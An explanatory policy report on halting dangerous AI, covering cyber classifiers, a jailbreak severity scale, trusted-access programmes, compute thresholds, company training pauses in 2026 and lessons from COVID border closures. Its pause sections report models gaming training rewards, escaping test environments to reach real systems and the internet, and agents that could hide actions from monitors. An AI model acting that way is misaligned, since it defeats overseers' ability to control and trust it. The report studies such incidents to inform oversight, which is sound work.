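Anthropic deliberately chose a strict setting for Fable 5's classifiers. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of water and power systems, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use is work that professional testers do every day and intruders also do, such as breaking into a system through a flaw. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign use covers debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block all prohibited and high-risk dual uses and to allow benign work.

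Anthropic blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, which it does not consider very worrying, so that fewer dangerous ones get through by mistake. Low-risk requests make up most of this safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic treats finding a flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can find it, and as high-risk otherwise. This is sensible, because blocking what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. The rule must be hard to apply, though, because the classifier would have to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

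The block rate of over 99 per cent for Anthropic's newer classifier applies only to Amazon's technique, and does not show how often the classifier would stop others. Anthropic also does not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. If the false-alarm rate rose by only half a percentage point, the classifier would block about 5,000 more of every million harmless requests. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, the new classifier added very little safety despite those extra refusals, and its only other benefit was that the government agreed to lift the order.

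### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

An official who hears of a new jailbreak has to judge whether a better classifier will do or the model has to go. Anthropic published a draft scale for such cases in July, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for the four criteria that Anthropic had announced when the order ended:

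- **Capability gain**, the advance on existing tools, gets the top score if the model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** scores zero if the technique works on only a single vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** scores higher the more of the work the model does and the less skill with AI models the attacker needs.
- **Discoverability** gets the full score if the technique is public and zero if a trusted researcher has kept it secret.

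If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, they may raise the final level above the calculated level but may not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would be severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

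Anthropic's tests would make the Amazon jailbreak a CJS-0, whereas officials would have started from a high capability gain. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. If they used similar methods, the technique was fairly easy to discover, but that would not affect the rating if the capability gain was zero. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on the capability-gain score, for which the developer has the best evidence and a strong interest in a low number. Officials would have little reason to trust the rating unless an outside tester assigned that score or at least checked it.

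The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has already released a successor to the draft, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's proposal. The framework uses nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and the score for capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model with no safeguards.

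The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Even a finished scale would rate only the jailbreak, so governments would still have to decide at what rating they want a model withdrawn.

### Who gets trusted access

A classifier can't distinguish the hospital engineer from an intruder, but a provider that has already vetted her can relax the classifier for her. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking high-risk work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

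The early arrangements depended heavily on the companies' own choices. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to verify defenders widely, while Anthropic had decided to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By June, Anthropic's list had grown to about 200, but the company declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place on the list.

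Both companies now take applications. Anthropic introduced three tiers in October 2026, and OpenAI has two, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Anthropic, with a target of two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks (reviews are running late) |
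| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, with no target |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, with separate approval | Authorised break-in tests and vulnerability research | OpenAI |

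Independent researchers can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes Mythos 5.2. This is a later version of the model that 40 organisations had in April. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2, as Mythos 5 did with Fable 5.

OpenAI is now the stricter of the two for individuals. Someone with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Daybreak Red. OpenAI says an individual must also have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key.

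The security key is meant to stop attackers from hijacking a vetted account. Anthropic addresses the same problem by requiring members to replace their software's digital keys at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, it no longer allows long-lived keys even in the lowest tier, and users must sign in with methods that resist phishing.

Self-employed penetration testers, whom clients hire to try to break into their systems, are the most obvious group excluded. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for its offensive tiers, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply to Anthropic, but only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can produce a recent report, contract or client reference. These rules keep out fake firms newly set up by criminals,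 but also honest new firms.

Less visible exclusions come from the companies' discretion. OpenAI weighs how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which probably favours large defenders over a small clinic. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also normally stores Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety, which some organisations with confidential records may be unable to accept. The US government takes part in reviews for the top tier, so a foreign grid operator that wants this level of testing needs an American review of its application.

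Trusted access is useful in an emergency only if the provider has vetted users beforehand. A provider cannot properly check a few thousand hospitals in an afternoon, but it can keep the hospitals it has already approved connected while cutting off everyone else.

### Resellers, cloud platforms and downloaded copies

A provider's checks work best on its direct customers. When a request comes through a cloud platform or another company's product, the provider may see only that company's account. Greenberg Traurig warned clients in June that a vendor might keep routing their requests to a suspended model unless they took steps to stop it. Clients had to look for the model under other names and in their software's fallback settings.

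Cloud platforms may also lack some of the provider's controls. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic normally requires for its verification programme, so only organisations with an exemption from its data-storage rules can use the programme there. Restoring a model also takes coordination. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms to follow.

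Both companies limit how vetted customers can share their access. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell their access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic approves some services for outside customers case by case, provided those customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It has also put Mythos 5 into its own security product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The hospital could then benefit from the model's work on its software without anyone there having unrestricted use of the model.

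One provider's careful controls do not apply to its competitors' models. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. A lax provider can still tighten its safeguards or close an account, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither for copies people have already downloaded.

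## How training and running AI can be halted

A provider's checks on its customers cannot cover a model that is still in training, a test inside the company or a copy that someone has downloaded. But all of these need chips, and whoever controls the chips can stop the work without knowing who is behind it. This may also interrupt work that nobody wants to stop, if it uses the same chips or others in the same building.

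### From one training run to whole classes of data centre

A developer's engineers can stop a single training run by ending the job on the computers running it. They need to know which run is at fault, but they don't have to stop anything else. They lose little work because developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February, when the company noticed that a Mythos model in training was learning to earn rewards without completing its tasks. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks before continuing.

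Noticing trouble in time is harder. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims for its monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause it. That is a sensible default, since a needless pause wastes some computing time and a missed escape could do much more damage. But even if staff and the monitoring system meet those targets, an agent might still have most of an hour to act.

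To halt a training run, a government would have to know that the run exists and order the developer to stop it. The government may not know about the run unless the law requires developers to report large ones.

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which can suspend a customer's account. The company has to know which account is responsible and, ideally, who is behind it, because a suspended customer can come back under another name. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strict identity checks for another reason, to stop an escaped AI system from renting computers for itself. Suspension ends everything the customer runs on the account, including ordinary databases and websites. If the customer sells an AI product, its users lose it too.

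A data centre's operator can disconnect the whole site from the internet or cut its power. Disconnection leaves the programs running but stops them from sending anything out, and it preserves evidence that a power cut might destroy. Either way, someone has to establish that the dangerous program is in that building. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing it through its internet address. They think shutdown is relatively straightforward if the program has stayed in data centres, but that tracing could be effectively impossible if it has spread to many personal computers. The site's other users also lose service unless they have a second site to switch to.

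A government can also forbid every training run above a set amount of compute, known as a compute threshold. To enforce the ban, it needs to know who has enough chips for such a run and how much compute they are using. The ban stops large runs whether the model is meant for hacking or medicine, but allows smaller runs and all inference.

The broadest measure is to shut down a class of data centres, such as every site with more than a certain number of AI chips, which would stop everything running there. Governments would need a list of those sites before the emergency and some authority over their operators, many of them abroad. Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a loss of control into three classes by severity and puts denying the AI system compute in the middle one. In the most severe class, officials shut down power and industrial production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something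 worse. He warns that a loss of power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

Even that might fail if the system has spread to personal computers. For that case, Barnett and colleagues can only suggest research into switching off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or using cyber weapons. Because they say it is unclear whether shutting down such a system is technically feasible, governments should not plan on being able to do it.

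### Calculating a compute threshold

A threshold is set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A training run's total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the utilisation and the time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed achieved in practice, and it is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data.

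According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run, for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that 100,000 chips can each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) and run at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. The last three figures are round numbers chosen for illustration, so the result is not an estimate for Astra.

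100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If a government had banned runs above 10²⁶ operations, this run would reach the limit after 29 days. It would pass 10²⁵ operations within three days. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, used that lower figure as a threshold for extra safety duties but did not ban training models above it.

The developer knows all four numbers, but an inspector may not know the utilisation. Suppose an inspector counts 30,000 of the same chips and knows they have been training one model for 90 days. At 20 per cent utilisation, the run would have reached less than half the 10²⁶ limit. At 60 per cent, it would have exceeded the limit by 40 per cent. The inspector would need the developer's records, or measurements taken inside the data centre, to determine whether the run was legal.

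Better algorithms make a threshold less effective because they let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year (again, a figure for illustration), the model that took 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would fall below the 10²⁶ limit in about 20 months. To keep prohibiting such models, the government would have to halve the limit every year as well. Reaching the limit in 90 days would take about 32,000 of these chips at first, but only about 1,000 after five years. Many more organisations can get 1,000 chips, so a rule that at first restricted a handful of companies would come to restrict a much larger group, most of them harmless, and would be much harder to enforce.

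Faster chips do not change the number of operations a run requires, so the threshold still applies to the same runs, but a developer can do them with fewer machines in a less conspicuous building.

A developer could also split the run in the example into four consecutive runs of about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, each starting from the previous one's checkpoint. The government could close this loophole by counting all the computing that went into a model, including the computing for earlier versions. If the developer instead spreads one run over several data centres, each operator sees only part of it, so someone has to add up the parts.

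Smaller runs that build on a finished model are harder to regulate. Much of a modern model's skill comes from post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Somebody could take a large open-weight model and make it much better at hacking with a run far below the limit. If the rule also counted the original developer's computing, it would catch that person, but also every student who adapted the same model to summarise lecture notes. For reasons like this, Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training, post-training and inference as three separate tasks.

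Regulators could instead base the limit on what a model can do. OpenAI's new monitoring rules, for example, apply to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, however much compute went into it. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but developers have to build at least part of a model before anyone can test it. In a fast-moving emergency, officials would probably have to start by limiting compute because they can measure it.

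### What a halt requires

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. They list 35 technical measures that a halt might use and grade how ready the technology for each was in July 2025. The highest grade means no technological hurdle remains, the middle grade means the measure needs significant work, and the lowest means it has no working prototype.

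| Purpose | No technological hurdle | Significant work needed | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres; monitoring them continuously | Gathering chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Controlling chip production | Spotting new factories; shutting factories down in a way outsiders can verify | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
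| Controlling how chips are used | Setting compute thresholds; monitoring or restricting whole data centres | Setting capability thresholds; deciding which data centres to watch; chips that can only do inference | Controls built into chips; monitoring by software; controls on consumer hardware |
| Watching developers | Compulsory reports; outside tests; espionage; protection for whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
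| Keeping models from spreading | Access for selected users only; limits on open release | Protecting model weights and secret algorithms | Models that run only on particular hardware; models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |
| Slowing research | Tracking key researchers; instructing models not to speed up AI research | Banning dangerous research; monitoring researchers' work | None listed |

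A measure can get a high grade without being in use. Chip tracking got one, but Barnett and colleagues also urge governments to begin tracking AI hardware internationally, because the job gets harder the longer they wait. Other highly graded measures are already at least partly in place. Government researchers test models from several developers, and trusted-access programmes limit who can use the strongest models.

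Automated auditing has advanced since July 2025. OpenAI's classifiers now examine a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When a model tries to break out of a test environment, an Anthropic classifier can block the action, end the task and alert a person. Each company runs these systems on its own work and decides what to do about the results, so a foreign government could not use them to check that either company had obeyed a halt.

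The grade for controls on whole data centres is generous, because it covers measures that would not all work equally well. These include switches that disable chips, limits on the connections between chips, and external measurements used to infer what the chips are doing. Disabling a chip is easy. Slowing the connections could also work, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas inference usually needs only small groups of them. External measurements such as power use could at best distinguish training from inference. They could not distinguish an attacker's use of a model from a hospital's, since both run the same model on the same kind of chip.

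The tools that could inspect individual jobs without relying on the operator are mostly in the last column. Governments that had to act now could therefore shut down a whole data centre, but they would need the operator's help to stop only the dangerous jobs. The operator knows its customers and can end one customer's jobs in minutes. If it refused, officials would have to cut power to the building.

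Better tools would also let a government end a broad shutdown sooner. Barnett and colleagues outline a plan in case governments act only after serious harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency, then monitor compute worldwide. They would keep chips off or let them run approved work, depending on how well inspectors could verify what the chips were doing. Without good verification, all work, including the hospital's, would have to wait. Another of their plans would halt the production of new AI chips, which rival states could verify much more easily. A production halt would not help in the first days of an emergency because existing chips would keep running.

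### Stopping training and stopping inference

Training produces a file of weights. Once the developer has copied that file to the computers that serve customers, those computers no longer depend on the training run, so halting all training would leave models already in service running unchanged.

A halt to training may not stop every dangerous action inside the company that orders it. A model can do damage during reinforcement learning, when it runs programs and uses other tools to attempt its tasks, but it can also do damage during an evaluation, which tests the model without changing it. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation, so a ban on training alone would have let it continue. OpenAI accounted for this straight after the incident by stopping its most advanced models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet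 access.

Stopping inference shuts off models already in use, which affects everyone who depends on them. A provider normally serves all its customers from shared pools of chips, which switch between customers' requests many times a second. If the chips stop, a hospital loses the assistant that drafts its discharge letters, a company loses the agent that handles its invoices, and a security team loses the model searching its software for flaws. Cutting power to a data centre that also hosts ordinary software would take down appointment systems and patient records that don't use AI.

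When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its customers could switch to another model. If governments closed every large data centre at once, customers could not switch, because the other models would stop too. Both legitimate organisations and criminals could still run open-weight models on their own machines.

A general halt to inference would also turn off some of the defences against AI. OpenAI uses models to monitor its other models, and expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If officials closed data centres to stop an AI system that had already spread elsewhere, they might disable the monitors and leave that system running. An order to halt inference should therefore at least exempt the systems used to detect the threat, which is possible only if someone has listed them beforehand.

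### The pauses companies imposed on themselves in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026. They did so mostly after models in tests or training had acted outside the limits set for them, in several cases on other organisations' real systems. These pauses are the best available evidence of how a halt works in practice. All were targeted restrictions, though some were much broader than others.

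The narrowest pause applied to one model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused its own staff's access to the model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI's later pauses covered much more of its research. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date it restarted its largest training run after the August pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports how the September pause ended.

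| Pause | What stopped | Length | Trigger | Conditions for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in July | Staff access to one long-running model | Not given in OpenAI's summary | New kinds of failure during internal use | New tests, better alignment, monitoring of whole tasks and more control for users; only limited access returned |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Stronger isolation, attack tests on research systems, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment |
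| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A research model's brief access to the internet | Attack tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no internet access during training |
| Anthropic, outside cyber evaluations | Tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities by outside organisations | Not given; over by 31 August | Unauthorised access to real systems during tests | New rules for testers on isolation, instructions and live monitoring |
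| Anthropic, training environments | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some environments were still paused on 31 August | The same incidents | A new classifier, with manual review for some environments |

During its August pause, OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations, partly to find out whether its new safeguards worked. After the Hugging Face incident, it set up a limited and more secure way for models to run code, then reviewed each job separately to decide whether it could resume. Safety research moved to the new systems first. Stopping a broad category of work and then releasing the harmless parts one by one is a good approach when nobody yet knows which part is dangerous, as long as someone sorts them quickly.

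Anthropic instead paused only the riskier training environments. A training environment is a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the rules for scoring it. Anthropic could continue with the others because it had already spent much of the spring examining its environments. In April it had frozen all changes to the environments for its main models for about a month. It found problems in more than a tenth of them and repaired those before using them again. This review did not prevent the incidents in July. Anthropic believes the review may have made them less severe, but that flaws it missed may have contributed to them.

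Outside evaluations posed a further problem because other organisations had built the test environments. Anthropic has asked testers to block internet access by default, to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Tasks need solutions because a model facing an impossible one is more likely to look for another way to complete it, such as attacking a computer outside the test.

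OpenAI's September pause covered the most activity. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. OpenAI says that it repaired the weaknesses and that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

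Those results raise doubts about the August pause. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August because its new safety and security requirements were in place, but the next pause began 23 days later, after a research model had reached the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and has not said whether the restarted run was involved. Still, the improvements that satisfied the company in August left gaps that its own agents could find in less than two weeks of searching. How hard people have tried to break the repairs is a better guide to whether a system is safe to restart than a deadline of two weeks or any other length.

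OpenAI also judged its own fixes. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its public products, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

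We can't tell from the companies' accounts whether the pauses prevented any harm, because nobody knows what the models would have done if the work had continued. Finding the flaws in September was a benefit, but OpenAI might have found them without stopping its other work. The companies also chose which pauses to describe, so the published cases may be the ones that reflect well on them.

The cost is almost as uncertain. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) quotes experts' estimates that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding lost research time. The new monitoring is a continuing expense, and OpenAI estimates that it needs about a fifth as much computing power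 as the inference it monitors.

These pauses are also weak evidence of how a government-ordered halt would work. The companies agreed with the restrictions, understood their own systems and could restart when they were satisfied. The pauses covered research, so they don't show what hospitals or firms would lose if inference stopped. An unwilling company might hide a run or argue that it fell outside the order, so officials would need a way to check. Anthropic says that any coordinated slowdown across the industry should be verifiable. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival relying on public statements would not have known that the pause was over.

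## What disease outbreaks show about buying time

The value of a restriction that only postpones a danger depends on what people do with the extra time. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, used their pauses to repair systems. Epidemiologists have studied delay closely, because governments have often closed borders knowing that some infected travellers would get through. How well their findings apply to AI depends largely on how fast the danger spreads. An infection takes days to pass from one person to the next, while anyone can copy an open-weight model as fast as they can download it.

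### How a leaky closure delays an epidemic

Suppose the number of people with an infection doubles every 4.2 days, and 100 infected travellers are about to enter a country that has no cases yet. The government closes the border and stops 90 of them. The other 10 get in, and the infection spreads at the same rate. Ten cases become 20, then 40, then 80, and pass 100 after a little more than three doublings, or two weeks. Without the closure, the country would have started with 100 cases, so the closure delayed the epidemic by two weeks.

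The general rule is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of infected travellers who still get in)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed to make up for the cut. The table applies the rule to two estimates from early 2020. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, put the epidemic's doubling time at 4.2 days. *Tracing and analysis of 288 early SARS-CoV-2 infections outside China* estimated that the number of infected travellers from Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, doubled every 2.8 days. If a tenth of the travellers get in, the logarithm is about 3.3, and 3.3 doublings of 4.2 days each take about 14 days.

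| Cut in infected arrivals | Delay if cases double every 2.8 days | Delay if cases double every 4.2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 days | 3 days |
| 77% | 6 days | 9 days |
| 90% | 9 days | 14 days |
| 99% | 19 days | 28 days |

Tightening the closure from 90 to 99 per cent stops only nine more travellers in every hundred, but it doubles the delay. The epidemic still grows as fast once it starts, and may end up almost as large.

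The rule overstates the delay if the infection is already in the country. With 50 cases inside the border, stopping 90 of the 100 infected travellers reduces the number of cases from 150 to 60, which delays the epidemic by less than six days. The rule can understate the benefit of a nearly complete closure. Many infected people infect nobody, so if only two or three get in, the epidemic may never start.

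The same arithmetic is discouraging for a leaked AI model. If the number of copies doubled every hour (an invented figure), cutting that number by 90 per cent would delay the spread by about three hours and 20 minutes. Even that may overstate the benefit, since thousands of people can download a file from one website at once, and an attacker needs only one copy.

The rule is more useful for things that spread from person to person, such as knowledge of a new jailbreak. If the number of criminals who knew a technique doubled every week, keeping it from 90 per cent of those about to learn it would delay its spread by about 23 days. Anthropic took about two weeks to build the classifier that ended the Fable 5 dispute, so a 23-day delay could be enough to finish a repair.

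### The Wuhan travel ban

On 23 January 2020, China stopped travel out of Wuhan, the city of 11 million people in Hubei where doctors had first noticed the new coronavirus. To estimate the ban's effect, Chinazzi and colleagues simulated the epidemic with and without it. They divided the world into more than 3,200 areas around airports and other transport hubs, and moved simulated travellers between them using airline data and, within China, location data from the internet company Baidu. They adjusted the simulation until it matched the infections other countries had found in travellers.

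Within China, the ban delayed the epidemic by only about three days. In the simulation, some 7,500 people in other parts of mainland China already had the virus the day before the ban began. *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days of the COVID-19 epidemic in China* also concluded that the restrictions came too late, because the virus reached 262 cities within 28 days.

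The ban helped other countries more. It initially cut the cases they imported from mainland China by 77 per cent, which by the rule above would mean a delay of about nine days. But imports started to rise again within two or three weeks. Before the ban, about 86 per cent of exported cases came from Wuhan. Afterwards, travellers from Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen carried the virus abroad instead.

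Chinazzi and colleagues then simulated the international flight restrictions that followed in February. If these cut travel to and from mainland China by 90 per cent but transmission within China stayed the same, other countries would detect 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. If travel fell by only 40 per cent but each infected person passed the virus to a quarter fewer people, they would detect 26 a day. The second combination does better because the reduction in transmission applies every time the virus passes to someone new, whereas the travel restriction applies only when someone crosses the border. With both the 90 per cent cut and the lower transmission, the figure falls to five.

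These estimates come from a simulation that used early data, and nobody can check them against what would have happened without a ban. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than any single figure because it follows from how epidemics grow.

Repairing vulnerable software in an AI emergency is like reducing transmission in an outbreak. Once a computer's flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it whichever model they use, so a modest restriction combined with fast repairs could prevent more harm than a severe restriction alone. The June order did badly by this standard because it took Mythos 5 away from security teams that were looking for flaws to repair.

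### When arrivals matter, and how well anyone knows

Closing a border achieves little once a country already has many infections. *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19* (Russell et al., 2020) estimated how many infected people would enter each country on an average day without travel restrictions, and compared that number with new infections inside the country.

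If people had travelled as much as they did a year earlier, arrivals from abroad would have accounted for more than 10 per cent of new cases in 102 of 136 countries in May 2020. By September, they would have accounted for no more than 10 per cent in 106 of 162 countries. At the lower travel volumes expected that September, the share was below 1 per cent in 44 countries. In 22 of those, the epidemic was also far from the tipping point at which each infected person infects one other on average and a small change can decide whether cases grow or shrink. Those 22 countries had the least to gain from travel restrictions. The ranges are wide (the 44 could be anything from 8 to 97), but a border closure that was worthwhile in May could have had almost no effect by September.

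This finding applies well to AI because it doesn't depend on how fast anything spreads. Before officials withdraw a model, they should ask how much of the dangerous help available to attackers comes from it. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic in effect argued that the same help was available elsewhere, as in the September case, while officials thought the situation was more like May. Attackers don't report which model they used, so nobody can calculate the ratio for AI as Russell and colleagues did for the virus.

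A closure also gains less time if it covers only one route. *Lessons from past pandemics* describes a simulation of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong, in which a 99 per cent cut in air travel from infected regions delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Restricting land travel from mainland China as well increased the delay to about three and a half weeks. Even a 99 per cent cut in travel reduced the size of the epidemic by no more than a tenth. A company that withdraws a model from its own website but leaves it running on a cloud platform has likewise closed only one route.

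The evidence for all such estimates is weak. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, collected 62 studies, 49 of them simulations, for its review *Can international travel-related control measures contain the spread of the COVID-19 pandemic?* The predicted delay from cutting cross-border travel ranged from less than a day to 85 days. Some of that range must be real, since the studies covered different countries and stages of the pandemic. But the reviewers had very low confidence in these results and expected the true effects to be substantially different. An earlier version of the review found delays of up to 26 days. According to *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, many of the studies behind that figure exaggerated the benefit because they ignored the measures China was already taking in Wuhan.

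Cochrane also looked at targeted measures. In eight of the nine studies that used real data, checking travellers for symptoms or known exposure found fewer than 54 per cent of infected people. Laboratory tests found between 58 and 90 per cent. Symptoms are easy to check, but people can carry the virus without them. Checking an AI customer's nationality or internet address has the same weakness, since neither reveals what the customer intends to do. The percentages can't be applied to AI, where an attacker can keep trying new accounts until one gets through.

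### New Zealand's closed border

New Zealand eliminated COVID-19 in 2020, helped by a nearly total border closure. From 15 March, it told all arrivals to isolate at home, and four days later it closed the border to everyone except returning residents and citizens. On 25 March, with 315 reported cases, it ordered people to stay at home. From 9 April, arrivals had to spend 14 days in government-run quarantine facilities. On 8 June, after 17 days without a new case, officials declared that the virus had stopped spreading in the community. The outbreak had killed 22 people.

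In *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control*, Binny, Baker and colleagues (2021) simulated the outbreak 5,000 times for each of several alternative timetables to find out which measures had mattered. Closing the border five days later would have produced 10 per cent more cases, while starting the lockdown five days later would have produced 64 per cent more. With the border measures but no strict lockdown, none of the simulations eliminated the virus, and almost 32,000 people died on average. That figure is probably too high, because the model left out any further reaction by the government or the public as deaths rose. The simulations still show that the border closure would have failed by itself, because enough infected people had already arrived.

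Binny and colleagues' conclusion that the timing of the lockdown mattered far more than the timing of the border measures holds for the number of cases, but the two delays reduced the chance of eliminating the virus about equally. That chance fell from 66 per cent to 55 per cent with a late border closure and to 57 per cent with a late lockdown, although one unusual traveller in the data probably accounts for part of the first drop.

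The closed border was most valuable after the lockdown had eliminated infections in the community, because any infected arrival could then have restarted the epidemic. Quarantine facilities were there to catch these cases. New Zealand went 101 days without community transmission that year, according to *Impact of the COVID‐19 related border restrictions on influenza and other common respiratory viral infections in New Zealand*. By 18 January 2021, it had recorded 25 COVID-19 deaths in a population of 5.1 million, according to *Going hard and early*. It kept border restrictions until July 2022, by which time most people had been able to get vaccinated.

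The closure succeeded because the government acted early, stopped the spread inside the country, quarantined arrivals, and kept the border restrictions until there was a vaccine. A country that acted even earlier might avoid a lockdown. Binny and colleagues note that Taiwan avoided a mass lockdown until May 2021 through early border closure, travel restrictions and quarantine.

If an AI system misbehaves on a company's own computers, the company can meet the same conditions by stopping every running copy, repairing the fault, and then watching the few connections it reopens. New Zealand could test people for leftover infections, but no equally good test exists for a copy of a model hidden on somebody else's computer. The strategy is hopeless for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

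### The Omicron travel bans

Scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021. When the World Health Organization declared it a variant of concern two days later, governments stopped almost all travel to and from South Africa. But Omicron had already reached Europe by 14 November. *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia as a potential source for early introduction of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* found this by tracing infected players and comparing the genes of their viruses.

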